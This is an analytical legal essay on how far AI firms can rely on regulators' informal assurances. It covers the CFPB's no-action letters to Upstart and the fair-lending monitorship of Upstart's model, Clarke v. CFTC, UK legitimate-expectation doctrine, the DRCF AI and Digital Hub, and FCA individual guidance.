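Upstart's model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early, and those predictions determine the interest rate. If the rate is higher than any participating bank allows, the applicant gets no loan. In its second application to the CFPB, Upstart (2020) reported that the model used more than 800 variables, including education and work history, and had been trained on over nine million repayment events.

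The main legal risk was violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other characteristics. A lender can violate it unintentionally if a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage and a fairer practice would serve the business as well. Upstart told the CFPB that nobody knew how much analysis a company had to do to show that an AI model complied. It also acknowledged that its model might reject members of protected groups at higher rates without enough business justification.

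The first letter came under a 2016 policy that bankers had disliked from the start. The ABA Banking Journal reported it under the headline *CFPB Finalizes Unavailing 'No-Action' Letter Policy* (2016). Staff of the CFPB (2017) told Upstart that they had "no present intention" to recommend action, and used most of the appendix to rule out any firmer reading of those words. Three years later, under a new policy, the CFPB (2020) made a commitment in its own name.

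| | 2017 letter | 2020 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Whose commitment? | The staff's | The Bureau's |
| What did it cover? | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation | Discrimination claims under the same law, or under the Bureau's power over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |
| How long? | Three years | 36 months |
| Could Upstart rely on it? | It was "not binding on the Bureau" in effect, and no safe harbour | Upstart "may reasonably rely" on it |
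| When could officials end it? | At any time, for any reason | When they found it necessary or appropriate to advance the policy's purposes |
| What about past conduct? | Staff could pursue it if Upstart's facts were wrong or it broke the conditions | The Bureau would not pursue it, with one exception |

The words "may reasonably rely" had some legal value because the CFPB was conceding, in advance and in writing, that reliance would be reasonable. The nonprofit in *Heckler* had been unable to prove that about its own reliance. Upstart would still have had to overcome the courts' general hostility to estoppel against the government, but it would have had a strong fair-notice argument against any penalty. No court appears to have ruled on the promise.

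The promise covered only Upstart's use of its model for unsecured, closed-end loans, as described in the application. The Bureau expressed no conclusion about what the law meant, endorsed nothing, and kept its ordinary powers to demand information.

In return, Upstart had to follow a confidential plan, which the Bureau summarised in the letter. The plan required Upstart to notify the Bureau before making significant changes to the model. Upstart also had to test periodically whether the model disadvantaged any group or predicted less accurately for some groups than for others, and give the Bureau the results. It had to look for less discriminatory versions that would meet its business needs, compare its model with others on access to credit, and let the Bureau see the code it used for this work. Apart from the plan, it had to report any harm to consumers that it had not foreseen in its application.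 The test-case developer agreed to no such terms. If it had received a letter on these terms, it would have had to write to the regulator before retraining its model, and its two years of silence would have put its protection at risk.

The exception for past conduct was narrow. After ending the letter, the Bureau could pursue Upstart for the period it covered only if Upstart had failed to comply substantially and in good faith with the terms and that failure had caused consumers substantial injury. The injury also had to be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed. So if Upstart kept every condition and the model discriminated anyway, the Bureau could stop the practice from then on but could not hold Upstart liable for what had already happened.

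### The model change in 2022

On 13 April 2022 Upstart notified the Bureau that it meant to add a large number of new variables. The Bureau asked for more time to study them. Upstart did not want to wait, so it applied to shorten the letter's term to the end of May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the Bureau treated this as a request to terminate. It ended the letter on 8 June, almost 18 months early.

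Upstart explained that it needed to keep its models accurate "during a period of significant economic change". Its head of policy, Nat Hoopes, also pointed out that the Bureau had just announced plans to move away from arrangements with individual companies, according to American Banker's *CFPB ends no-action letter with fintech lender Upstart Network*. By then the letter may have looked like a lot of paperwork for a benefit that would soon expire.

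The two sides' obligations were less clear than the Bureau later suggested. In announcing the termination, the CFPB said that Upstart could now change its model "without need for CFPB review and approval". But the 2020 letter required only notice. Any need for approval came from the letter's limits. Its promise covered the model "as described", so if Upstart changed the model substantially without an amended letter, the promise might no longer apply. Upstart could have taken that risk, but it chose to give up the letter instead.

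In the termination order, the Bureau said that it had "not endorsed Upstart's model" and had never done the analysis it would need to decide whether the model broke the law. By then, Upstart had held letters for nearly five years in which the Bureau promised not to enforce the law against the model. The Bureau also said it would have to monitor the model more rigorously if the letter continued, because people might mistake the letter for an endorsement.

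### What the monitor found

While the letter was in force, outsiders were testing the same model for racial bias. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study suggesting that Upstart charged more to borrowers who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the study but, after talks with the group and with the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as independent monitor. The parties signed the agreement on 1 December 2020, the day after the CFPB issued its second letter.

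The monitor divided the approval rate of each protected group by the approval rate of a comparison group. If a lender approved 50 per cent of white applicants and 44 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.88. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter in practice, if it was unlikely to be due to chance. It did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness at this stage, because even a legitimate measure of creditworthiness might have a fairer substitute.

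Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) reported a disparity of this size for Black applicants. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found the same in data from the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. Upstart held the letter throughout both quarters. For the 2021 data, the monitor looked only at people who met at least one bank's basic requirements, so it could attribute the gap to Upstart's model rather than the banks. It found no comparable gap in interest rates and no good evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race.

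The monitor added that such a gap does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, and that it often finds one in other lenders' models. The next legal questions are whether the model serves a legitimate business need and whether a fairer model would serve that need equally well. The monitor identified an alternative that would have reduced the gap and would probably have performed well enough. But Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

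Upstart accepted most of the advice from its monitor, Relman Colfax, but the two never agreed on how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer result. Because a model's measured accuracy is always somewhat uncertain, the monitor proposed accepting an alternative whose expected performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, and argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably worse. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that lenders would rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative if it had to match the original's performance exactly.

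The CFPB's earlier checks had been more reassuring. In 2019 its officials reported "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis", according to American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. They had tested whether Upstart's model produced greater disparities than a traditional one, whereas the monitor compared Black and white applicants within Upstart's model. Both results can be right, because a model can approve more people of every race than the old methods did and still approve Black applicants less often than white ones. Upstart made a similar argument in its defence, saying that it approved 43 per cent more Black borrowers than traditional credit scoring would.

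Nobody has established that there was any illegal discrimination for the letter to shield. But the CFPB had promised not to bring the one kind of case in which a court could have decided how fair a lending model has to be, and it didn't settle the question through guidance either. When the monitorship ended in 2024, Upstart, the two advocacy groups and the monitor all asked regulators to explain how lenders should look for less discriminatory models and when they must adopt them. Upstart had applied for its letters because the law was unclear on much the same point.

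### The Bureau changes its mind

The CFPB has now abandoned its no-action programme twice. It let the 2019 policy lapse on 30 September 2022, saying that the policy had not helped consumers as intended and gave outsiders too little opportunity to take part. ICBA, the community banks' trade association, had supported the policy, according to its *CFPB Ending No-Action Letter, Sandbox Policies* (2022).

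In January 2025, days before President Trump returned to office, the CFPB brought the letters back under much stricter conditions. Its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* criticized the old system, partly by citing Upstart's case. Upstart had gone public about two weeks after receiving its second letter, with an initial market value of $1.88 billion, and in 2021 its partners used its platform to make 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. The Bureau complained that Upstart had become the market leader even though other companies had similar models, and that observers had read the letter as official approval.

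The Bureau did not show that the letter caused Upstart's growth. It also overstated the monitor's role by saying the monitor was appointed to determine whether the model complied with the law, when the monitor had drawn no conclusion about that. Still, the worry about favouritism was reasonable. A letter that removes a legal risk for one company but not for its rivals gives that company an advantage with investors and banks, whatever disclaimers it contains.

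Under the new policy, the Bureau would never give only one firm a letter on a topic, and would invite the applicant's competitors to apply. It would publish applications for 60 days of comment. Applicants would have to show that their product met a need no existing product met, and could not advertise the letter. The Bureau would refuse firms with a recent enforcement record and generally turn away applications from its own former lawyers. Letters would last two years.

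The condition on product changes would have mattered most to an AI company. If a firm materially altered its product so that it no longer fitted the description in the letter, the letter would end automatically unless the Bureau had approved a modification. The Bureau expected to decide on complete requests within 30 days. Upstart had released nine major versions of its model and many minor ones between 2014 and 2020, so it might have spent much of each year either waiting for approval or unsure whether its letter was still in force. The Bureau also reserved the right to pursue past conduct if its own decision to grant the letter had been unlawful, so the firm bore the risk of the Bureau's mistakes.

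Companies had little time to try this, because the Bureau withdrew the policy on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. The Bureau cited a general preference for not issuing guidance and, according to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute what the documents said. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". But Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, still lists the policy as withdrawn and shows no successor.

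Upstart's letter had already ended, so these reversals did not break any promise to the company, but they would have made the letter difficult to renew. A company that plans a product over ten years cannot assume that a programme like this will still exist when its two- or three-year letter runs out.

### Sandbox approvals

The CFPB also ran a sandbox, whose approvals gave stronger legal protection than no-action letters. A no-action letter gives its holder only the Bureau's assurance that it will not sue. In a sandbox approval, the Bureau concludes that a product complies with the law and gives its reasons. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) explains that this conclusion makes available the statutory safe harbours in the two lending laws, and a third for electronic payments.

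The Bureau made this less clear by adding that an approval "cannot bind, and never could bind" states or private plaintiffs, a sentence it also used about no-action letters. That is plainly correct for the letters, but for approvals it is hard to reconcile with statutes that remove liability altogether, and a court would presumably follow the statute. Some state attorneys general had objected to the sandbox because they feared it would undermine their own enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*.

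To approve Upstart's model under the discrimination law, the Bureau would have had to do the analysis it said in 2022 it had never done. Probably the most important practical difference between the two forms is that officials need to understand a product better to responsibly certify that it is lawful than to promise to leave it alone.

Even the stronger form, an approval, ended when a company wanted to change its product. In December 2020 the Bureau approved Payactiv's scheme, which gives workers early access to wages they have earned. In June 2022 it told Payactiv it was considering ending the approval because the company's public statements had wrongly suggested an endorsement. Payactiv then disclosed that it planned to change its fees, which would have required an amended approval. Like Upstart a few weeks earlier, it asked the Bureau to end the arrangement so that it could make the change.

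### Clarke v. CFTC

Upstart gave up its letter voluntarily. The leading case on a letter withdrawn against the recipient's will concerns PredictIt, a website where people bet on elections and other political events. Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand set it up as a research project. In 2014, CFTC staff wrote a no-action letter that let it operate without registering as an exchange. The conditions included limits of 5,000 traders per contract and $850 per trader in each contract.

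In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter. They accused the university of breaking the letter's conditions but did not explain how, and ordered PredictIt to close all its contracts within about six months. Traders sued, as did academics who used the data and the companies that ran the site, but the university did not. When the trial court failed to rule on their request for an injunction, the plaintiffs appealed to the Fifth Circuit.

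The CFTC argued that a court could not review the withdrawal because it was not "final" agency action. To be final, a decision must end the agency's deliberations and have legal consequences. The Fifth Circuit found that the withdrawal did both. The division had made up its mind, and it had taken away a benefit recognised by the CFTC's own rules, which make a no-action letter binding on the division that issues it. The letter also counted as a licence under the Administrative Procedure Act, which defines the term to include any "form of permission". To revoke a licence, an agency must normally give written notice of what the holder did wrong and a chance to put it right.

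According to Justia's summary of *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), the court found that the withdrawal of PredictIt's no-action letter was probably arbitrary because the staff had given no reasons. The staff tried to supply some after oral argument, but this only persuaded the court that the challengers were likely to win. The court told the trial judge to let PredictIt keep running while the case continued.

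Other appeals courts had refused to review no-action letters. In *Kixmiller v. SEC* (1974), the D.C. Circuit would not hear a shareholder's complaint that SEC staff had let a company leave his proposal off the ballot. In *Board of Trade v. SEC* (1989), the Seventh Circuit refused to hear a futures exchange's objection to a letter favouring a competitor. Both courts saw the letters as staff advice that did not change anyone's legal rights. These decisions conflict with *Clarke*, but less than they first appear to. The earlier challengers objected to letters written to someone else, while PredictIt had run a business under its own letter for eight years. SEC staff are also not bound by rule to follow their own letters.

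A more fundamental objection is that a no-action letter is a decision not to prosecute. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally stay out of such decisions, because an agency has to choose which violations deserve its limited time. On this argument, staff who are free to leave a firm alone are equally free to stop. The Fifth Circuit did not accept this, because the presumption in *Chaney* protects a refusal to act, and the CFTC staff had acted by cancelling a permission and ordering a market to shut. The objection is stronger where officials only say they no longer promise restraint and leave the firm to decide what to do next.

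On this reasoning, Upstart could probably have challenged a sudden cancellation of its 2020 letter, in which the Bureau itself had made a commitment and limited its grounds for ending it. A challenge over the 2017 letter would have been weaker, because staff had expressly called that letter non-binding and revocable for any reason. The test-case developer would have the weakest claim, because it could hardly call an email saying that its tests "look sufficient" a form of permission if it never needed permission to release the model.

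*Clarke* ended in a settlement. In July 2025 the CFTC, under new leadership friendlier to prediction markets, issued an amended letter without the cap on traders. Later that month the trial court entered final judgment for PredictIt and declared the earlier attempt to close it invalid, according to a PredictIt press release (2025). The Supreme Court therefore never considered the dispute, and the Fifth Circuit's opinion remains a preliminary ruling that courts elsewhere do not have to follow.

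The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Court to CFTC* (2023) predicted that the decision would make agencies more cautious and that no-action relief might become rarer and slower to obtain, as Ray also feared. But the letters to Aristotle, Polymarket and others show that CFTC staff were still granting such relief readily at the end of 2025, at least to an industry the administration favored.

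## Legitimate expectations in British law and advice from the AI and Digital Hub

American firms that relied on an official's assurance have mostly had to argue about due process or the wording of a statute. British law offers a more direct argument, legitimate expectation, which can succeed if breaking a clear assurance would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. Claimants usually raise it in judicial review, the procedure for challenging a public body's decisions in court. A firm's chances depend mainly on how the official phrased the assurance and what the firm disclosed when it asked.

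### How the doctrine replaced estoppel

In 1989 East Sussex County Council built a waste treatment plant and soon put it up for sale. A possible buyer wanted to use the waste to generate electricity and asked whether this would need planning permission. The county's planning officer thought it would not, and said so in a report to a council committee. The committee then resolved to relax a condition restricting the use of machinery at night, provided that somebody produced a satisfactory noise control plan. Any buyer could have applied for a formal ruling on whether electricity generation needed permission, but none did. Reprotech, which knew about the committee's resolution, bought the business for £5.7 million. In 1994 the council told Reprotech that the planning officer's opinion did not bind it. Reprotech applied for planning permission, met local opposition, and went to court instead.

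Reprotech won twice before losing in the House of Lords in *East Sussex County Council, R v.; Ex Parte Reprotech (Pebsham) Ltd* (2002). Lord Hoffmann pointed out that a formal ruling involved more than the council and the applicant, because the application went on a public register and the district council and central government could both intervene. If an officer's opinion had the same effect, the public and both of those bodies would lose their say. He thought estoppel would have failed even against a private company, because "everyone knows" that a developer who wants a binding answer has to apply for one.

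Hoffmann went further than he needed to and said that estoppel did not belong in planning law at all. Lord Denning had used it, or something close to it, to hold councils to what their officials told developers. In a 1967 case, a council declined by letter to consider an application because it believed the law already permitted the development, and the Court of Appeal treated the letter as a binding ruling. Hoffmann doubted that decision, and he also distinguished it because that council had meant its letter to settle the matter. In his view, estoppel deals with fairness between two parties, whereas a planning decision affects everybody nearby. He thought public law had already taken what was useful from estoppel and should now "stand upon its own two feet", using legitimate expectation.

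Edwards and Martin, in *Legitimate concern*, thought it unclear whether developers would find a legitimate expectation harder to establish than an estoppel. Later the same year, the Court of Appeal decided *Henry Boot Homes Limited v Bassetlaw District Council*, in which a housebuilder argued that the council's behaviour had entitled it to start work in breach of a planning condition. The judges thought such claims would very rarely succeed in planning cases because other people's interests are at stake. They added that the company was experienced and knew exactly what risk it was running. A regulator in a dispute about AI safety would cite this case, since the safety of a widely used model also affects people who had no part in the regulator's conversation with the developer. The AI developer would do better to cite tax cases, in which the dispute is mainly between one taxpayer and the state.

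### What a firm has to prove

The usual wording of the test for a legitimate expectation comes from a tax case, *MFK Underwriting* (1990). Investors had asked the Inland Revenue, then the UK's tax authority, how it would tax returns on certain bonds, and they sued unsuccessfully when it took a less generous view than they expected. The case summary *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn* quotes the judgment as requiring an assurance to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The court also asks whether breaking the assurance would be substantially unfair, and whether keeping it would prevent the authority from carrying out its statutory duties.

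In the same case, Lord Justice Bingham said that taxpayers can hold the Revenue to an answer only if they describe the specific transaction in full, identify the ruling they want, make plain that they want a fully considered one, and say how they intend to use it. A claim can therefore fail because the question was casual, even if the answer was clear.

General guidance can also create an expectation, but courts read it as a whole. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Davies and another) v The Commissioners* (2011), usually known as *Gaines-Cooper*, taxpayers relied on a Revenue booklet, IR20, which they said set an easier standard than the law for when somebody who moves abroad stops being resident in the UK. Four of the five justices disagreed, because other parts of the booklet pointed towards the stricter standard. The taxpayers also argued that the Revenue had long applied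 the booklet more generously, but they did not have enough evidence of a settled practice. Firms that want to rely on a regulator's habits will often have the same difficulty, since they rarely see how it treats others.

The disclosure requirement mattered in *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex Parte Matrix Securities Ltd* (1994). Matrix was promoting a property investment in London's Docklands that depended on generous tax allowances. It wrote to a local tax inspector, who confirmed that investors would get them, but head office then revoked the assurance. Lord Griffiths said that the inspector had "made a bad mistake" and that a careful reading of the letter would have shown him that the scheme was tax avoidance or at least needed a specialist's attention. But according to Estates Gazette's *R v Commissioners of Inland Revenue, ex parte Matrix Securities Ltd*, the promoters had not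 disclosed all the details, so the Revenue could withdraw its clearance.

*Matrix* also bears on authority, because head office had warned in an earlier letter that assurances from local offices would not be binding. A firm that has received such a warning cannot easily claim that it trusted the local office. Courts can be more forgiving where there is no warning. In *Timothy Rex Bamber, R (on the application of) v Commissioners of HMRC*, a tax officer had negotiated her first agreement of that kind with the travel company MyTravel. A senior colleague had picked her for the job, and the judge saw no reason for the company to have thought her unsuitable.

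A firm that proves all this can still lose if the public interest justifies breaking the promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had moved a small group of severely disabled patients into a new home and promised that they could stay for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the home, largely because of the cost. The Court of Appeal itself weighed the patients' interests against the authority's reasons and held the authority to its promise. Hoffmann cited the case in *Reprotech* but noted that the law protects a person's home much more strongly than ordinary property. A company's interest in keeping a product on sale would get no more protection than ordinary property, and probably less.

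The authority must at least give its reasons. In *Paponette and others v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* (2010), reported by ICLR, taxi operators in Port of Spain had agreed to move to a competitor's site after the government assured them about who would control it. The government later gave the competitor control and offered the court no evidence of why. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from Trinidad and Tobago, refused to infer from the broken assurances alone that the government had a good reason.

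Courts are more deferential when a promise involves major public policy. *The United Policyholders Group and Others v The Attorney General* (2016) arose after Trinidad's government promised to support a large insurer during the 2009 banking crisis. The policyholders claimed that the government elected in 2010 had broken that promise, and the Privy Council rejected their claim. A regulator that tightened its approach to AI after a serious accident could expect similar deference.

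Reliance has a less definite role in legitimate expectations than in estoppel. The law article *The Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations* separates a claimant's interest in getting what an authority promised from the interest in not being worse off for having believed it. English courts can protect the first interest, so a claimant does not strictly have to prove reliance. In practice, serious unfairness is hard to show without reliance, and the Court of Appeal said in *Begbie* (2000) that successful claims without it would be exceptional. An AI company that had spent heavily on a launch would have evidence of reliance, but it would still need to show that it had received a clear assurance.

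### The Hub's conditions

The AI and Digital Hub was a free advice service for companies whose plans raised questions for more than one regulator. Four regulators ran it through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. Firms of any size could apply if their product was innovative, involved AI or digital technology and offered some benefit to consumers, businesses or the economy. The regulators aimed to answer within eight weeks of accepting a query.

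Every participant had to accept a set of conditions, and the version the DRCF issued in May 2024 addresses nearly every part of the test for a legitimate expectation.

| Condition | Likely effect on a claim |
|---|---|
| The advice answers a specific query and is not "a full examination or audit" | The firm cannot treat silence about a risk as an assurance that there is none |
| It depends on the facts the firm supplied and the law on that date | Any assurance lapses if the facts were incomplete or either of them changes |
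| The firm must tell the Hub immediately about anything that would affect the advice | A firm that holds something back fails for the same reason as Matrix |
| The firm need not rely on the advice and remains responsible for compliance | The regulators can describe any reliance as the firm's own choice |
| The advice "does not fetter the discretion" of any regulator, whose position may change | The assurance carries an express qualification |
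| The regulators give it without prejudice to later enforcement | The firm has no promise of immunity |
| The firm may not suggest that the regulators approved its product | The firm has accepted that the advice is not an approval |
| The advice does not affect third parties' rights or bind courts | The firm has no protection against customers who sue |

Participants also had to keep the advice confidential. They could show it to their lawyers and auditors, along with its disclaimers, but needed permission to share it with anyone else, including investors.

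### Whether the disclaimers defeat every expectation

The regulators' legal argument is straightforward. The law requires an assurance without relevant qualification, and a statement that the regulator may still take enforcement action is clearly a relevant qualification. The firm agreed to that before it received any advice. In *Matrix*, a warning in an earlier letter counted against the promoters, and the Hub's warnings are more explicit and appear in the advice itself. The regulators also have a reasonable policy argument, similar to the US government's in *Richmond*. They were answering novel questions in eight weeks, without testing anything, and might not have offered the service if each answer could bind them.

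A firm could reply that the words about fettering discretion add almost nothing, because they restate existing law. No British authority can lawfully give up a discretion that Parliament has told it to exercise, and the courts developed the doctrine of legitimate expectation with that rule already in place. If restating the rule were enough to defeat an expectation, the rule itself would have defeated every earlier claim, including Coughlan's. The reservation of enforcement powers is a bigger obstacle, though a firm might argue that it covers only new facts and changes of position, and does not let a regulator punish conduct it had described as lawful at the time.

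The advice was also sometimes definite. The DRCF's *Regulatory Considerations for Building AI-Powered Accessible Digital Services* (2025) is an anonymised version of advice to "Business H", whose AI tools help social housing tenants use online services. One tool reformats text for people with dyslexia. Data protection law requires an additional legal justification, called an Article 9 condition, for handling health data. The ICO told Business H that it would need one if it recorded that a user had dyslexia. If it only offered the formatting and did not collect or store anything about the user's condition, the ICO said, "an Article 9 condition will not be necessary." That is a clear legal conclusion on stated facts. The advice was much more guarded on other questions, such as whether Business H or its clients were legally responsible for deciding how to use the data, which the ICO left Business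 H to work out.

Suppose the ICO later fined Business H for having no Article 9 condition during a period when it stored nothing about anyone's dyslexia. Many judges would find that unfair despite the disclaimers, and would probably look for a way to stop it. They might find it easier to hold that the fine was irrational, or that the ICO had ignored an obviously relevant fact, than to hold that Business H had received an unqualified promise.

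The DRCF made one firmer promise in its answers to frequently asked questions. If a firm shared information suggesting that its planned product might break the law, the regulators said, "we will inform you of this." A firm that disclosed a problem and heard nothing could argue that it had a legitimate expectation of a warning. The regulators would answer that they stated in the conditions that the advice would not identify every risk. That answer may be right where a problem was hard to see, but it is weaker if the firm described the problem in its application.

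The disclaimers probably defeat a claim to immunity. They are less likely to excuse a regulator that never considers its earlier advice when deciding whether to act or how large a fine to impose. The US Supreme Court treated the disclaimer in *Regents* in much the same way. No British court appears to have ruled on the Hub's conditions.

### What the pilot produced

The Hub ran for about a year from April 2024. Whittaker, in *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*, reports that it received 30 applications, gave nine organisations full responses and partly helped another 11. The regulators published eight case studies on subjects such as age checks, financial advertising and faults in third-party software, but none on testing the safety of a general-purpose AI model.

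Participants said that the advice had saved them time and money and made them more confident. One told the regulators that "you almost gained a competitive edge" from knowing that you were in line with the rules, although the conditions were meant to prevent that belief, or at least to stop firms advertising it. Another said that the advice had sped up its investment process. These comments suggest that informal advice can have commercial value without much legal force, but they come from a few participants and were reported by the service's own organisers. Nine full responses are far too few to tell whether regulators will stand by such advice when something goes wrong.

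In October 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one subject at a time. It began with agentic AI, meaning systems that can take actions without a person prompting each step. The regulators invited written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, with companies including Salesforce and Skyscanner. The following April the DRCF (2026) published the main points, which were mostly things firms had told the regulators. Firms complained that agents act much faster than anyone can check them, and asked for clearer rules about who is liable. The new Hub may help regulators more than the original did, but a firm would find it very hard to find an assurance in a summary of what other firms had said.

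### Individual guidance from the FCA

The FCA makes a much stronger promise in its own handbook than it made through the Hub. The part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 headed *Rules and Guidance* (2020) gives it a broad power to issue guidance, which it can use to advise one firm about its particular circumstances. Under the handbook chapter *Individual guidance*, anyone can ask for this advice, but the FCA expects them to have researched the question first and will not discuss an unnamed client. It gives high priority to questions about how established requirements apply to innovative products.

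The FCA promises in section SUP 9.4 of its handbook, *Reliance on individual guidance*, that if a person follows current written guidance in the circumstances it was meant for, the FCA "will proceed on the footing that the person has complied" with the relevant part of the rule. The FCA last amended that sentence in 2013, and it still stands. The promise protects a firm's past conduct but doesn't commit the FCA to the same advice forever.

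How far a firm can rely on FCA guidance depends partly on how formal the request and reply were, and on whether the firm supplied all the relevant information. Guidance stops being effective if its premises no longer hold because the firm's circumstances or the underlying rule have changed. The FCA's promise does not cover oral guidance, though a firm can ask the FCA to confirm it in writing. A firm's clients can still sue it, and a court may read the rule differently from the FCA.

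Although SUP 9.4 is itself labelled as guidance, it can still support a legitimate expectation claim, because courts look for a clear assurance and do not require a binding rule. The FCA gave this assurance as an institution, so a firm would not have to prove that a junior official had authority to give it. The firm would only have to show that the guidance it received met the conditions.

The same FCA staff could therefore answer the same question with very different consequences, depending on whether they answered through the Hub. Hub advice was written, addressed to one firm and based on its plans, which fits the handbook's description of individual guidance quite well. A Hub participant might argue that SUP 9.4 covered the FCA's part of the answer. The FCA would point to the conditions the firm had accepted specifically for that advice, and would probably win. A firm with a purely financial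 question would not have faced this risk, since the Hub took only questions that concerned at least two regulators.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, two schemes in which firms try out AI with the FCA's support. Published examples are not individual guidance, so a bank that copied one could not rely on SUP 9.4. It might instead rely on the handbook's policy on penalties, under which the FCA does not act against behaviour that it considers to have been in line with its published guidance at the time. A firm in live testing could rely on SUP 9.4 if the FCA gave it a written view on how a rule applied to the firm's system, unless the terms of the test ruled that out.

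### Ministers and personal AI agents

Ministers have been pressing regulators to give more guidance of this kind. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026), the technology and business secretaries, asked each regulator in January to publish a plan by May. The plans were to cover guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, and sandboxes where legal uncertainty was holding firms back. The ministers also asked regulators to report every year on how their approach had helped innovation and growth. The 19 recipients included the ICO, FCA and CMA, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026).

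The ministers asked regulators to make their approval processes work for products that change after approval, for which informal advice goes out of date fastest. They did not ask anyone to make guidance more binding. A regulator that has to report on innovation every year has a reason to give encouraging answers but no new legal duty to stand by them.

By the autumn the regulators were becoming more concerned about personal AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, which can act for consumers online. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explained how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as updating ministers on the regulators' joint work and setting out what they expect of firms bringing agents to market.

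Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reads it as a warning to the big technology companies to talk to regulators "early and openly" before launching. The regulators acknowledged that some firms had done so but complained that engagement had "not been consistently early or open". The complaint creates no expectation in a firm's favour, since the regulators addressed it to ministers and promised firms nothing. It could count against a firm. A company that launched an agent without speaking to the regulators would struggle to claim that they had misled it, and after the October statement it could hardly claim to have thought existing law did not apply.

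A week later the FCA set out its own position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), some agents may need FCA authorisation when they launch, and others may develop in ways that bring them within regulation later. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. It plans to update the page regularly, so a firm that relies on it would be wise to keep a dated copy.

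### The test case in Britain

Suppose the official who wrote that the developer's safety tests "look sufficient" worked for one of these four regulators, and that regulator now wants to fine the developer for the harm. The developer would argue that the email gave it a legitimate expectation that the regulator would treat its testing as adequate.

The developer's claim would probably fail, first because "look sufficient" is too ambiguous to be a clear assurance. The developer did better than Matrix on disclosure because it described its tests, but it never made plain that it wanted a fully considered ruling or said that it would rely on the answer in deciding to release the model. Hoffmann's remark about planning officers would also apply if the regulator had a formal procedure for giving guidance and the developer had ignored it. A court would have to weigh even a clear promise against public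 safety, and after a serious accident the regulator would have little trouble giving reasons for breaking the promise, which Trinidad's government failed to do in *Paponette*.

Advice through the Hub would have been more careful and would have come from the regulators jointly, but it would have been explicitly subject to later enforcement. It would also have covered only the four regulators' own areas of law, so the developer could have learned whether its model complied with data protection or consumer law, for example, but not whether the model was safe in general. The developer's two years of silence might not have broken the Hub's conditions, because participation ended when a firm received its advice. This would have helped the developer little, since the advice applied only to the product the firm had described.

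The developer's best chance would be with the FCA. Suppose its model advises consumers on loans, and the official wrote that the tests satisfied a particular FCA rule. An email is written guidance, so under SUP 9.4 the FCA should treat the original release as compliant with that rule, provided the developer disclosed everything relevant. The retrained model, with its new tools, is harder to defend. If those tools let it arrange loans as well as discuss them, the developer might by then have needed FCA authorisation, and nobody had told the official that the model could do this.

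## Comfort letters from competition authorities

The FCA's promise covers one firm's compliance with FCA rules. A firm that wants to cooperate with its rivals needs a different reassurance, because competition law makes many agreements between rivals illegal. Some leaders of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now want the industry to slow down together for safety. Such an agreement can closely resemble a cartel.

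### Why the Commission closed files by letter

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm. Under Regulation 17 of 1962, only the European Commission could grant an exemption, and firms generally had to notify an agreement to get one. They notified far more agreements than the Commission could rule on. In the European Court of Justice case *Procureur de la République v Giry and Guerlain* (1980), the Commission reported that it had received 32,017 timely notifications of agreements that predated the system and had closed the file on 30,840 of them.

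A formal exemption required an investigation, a published notice inviting comments and a reasoned decision. The Commission could finish much sooner by sending the firm a letter saying that it saw no need to act and was closing the file. Many firms were willing to accept this, partly because the regulation itself protected them from fines for carrying out a notified agreement as they had described it.

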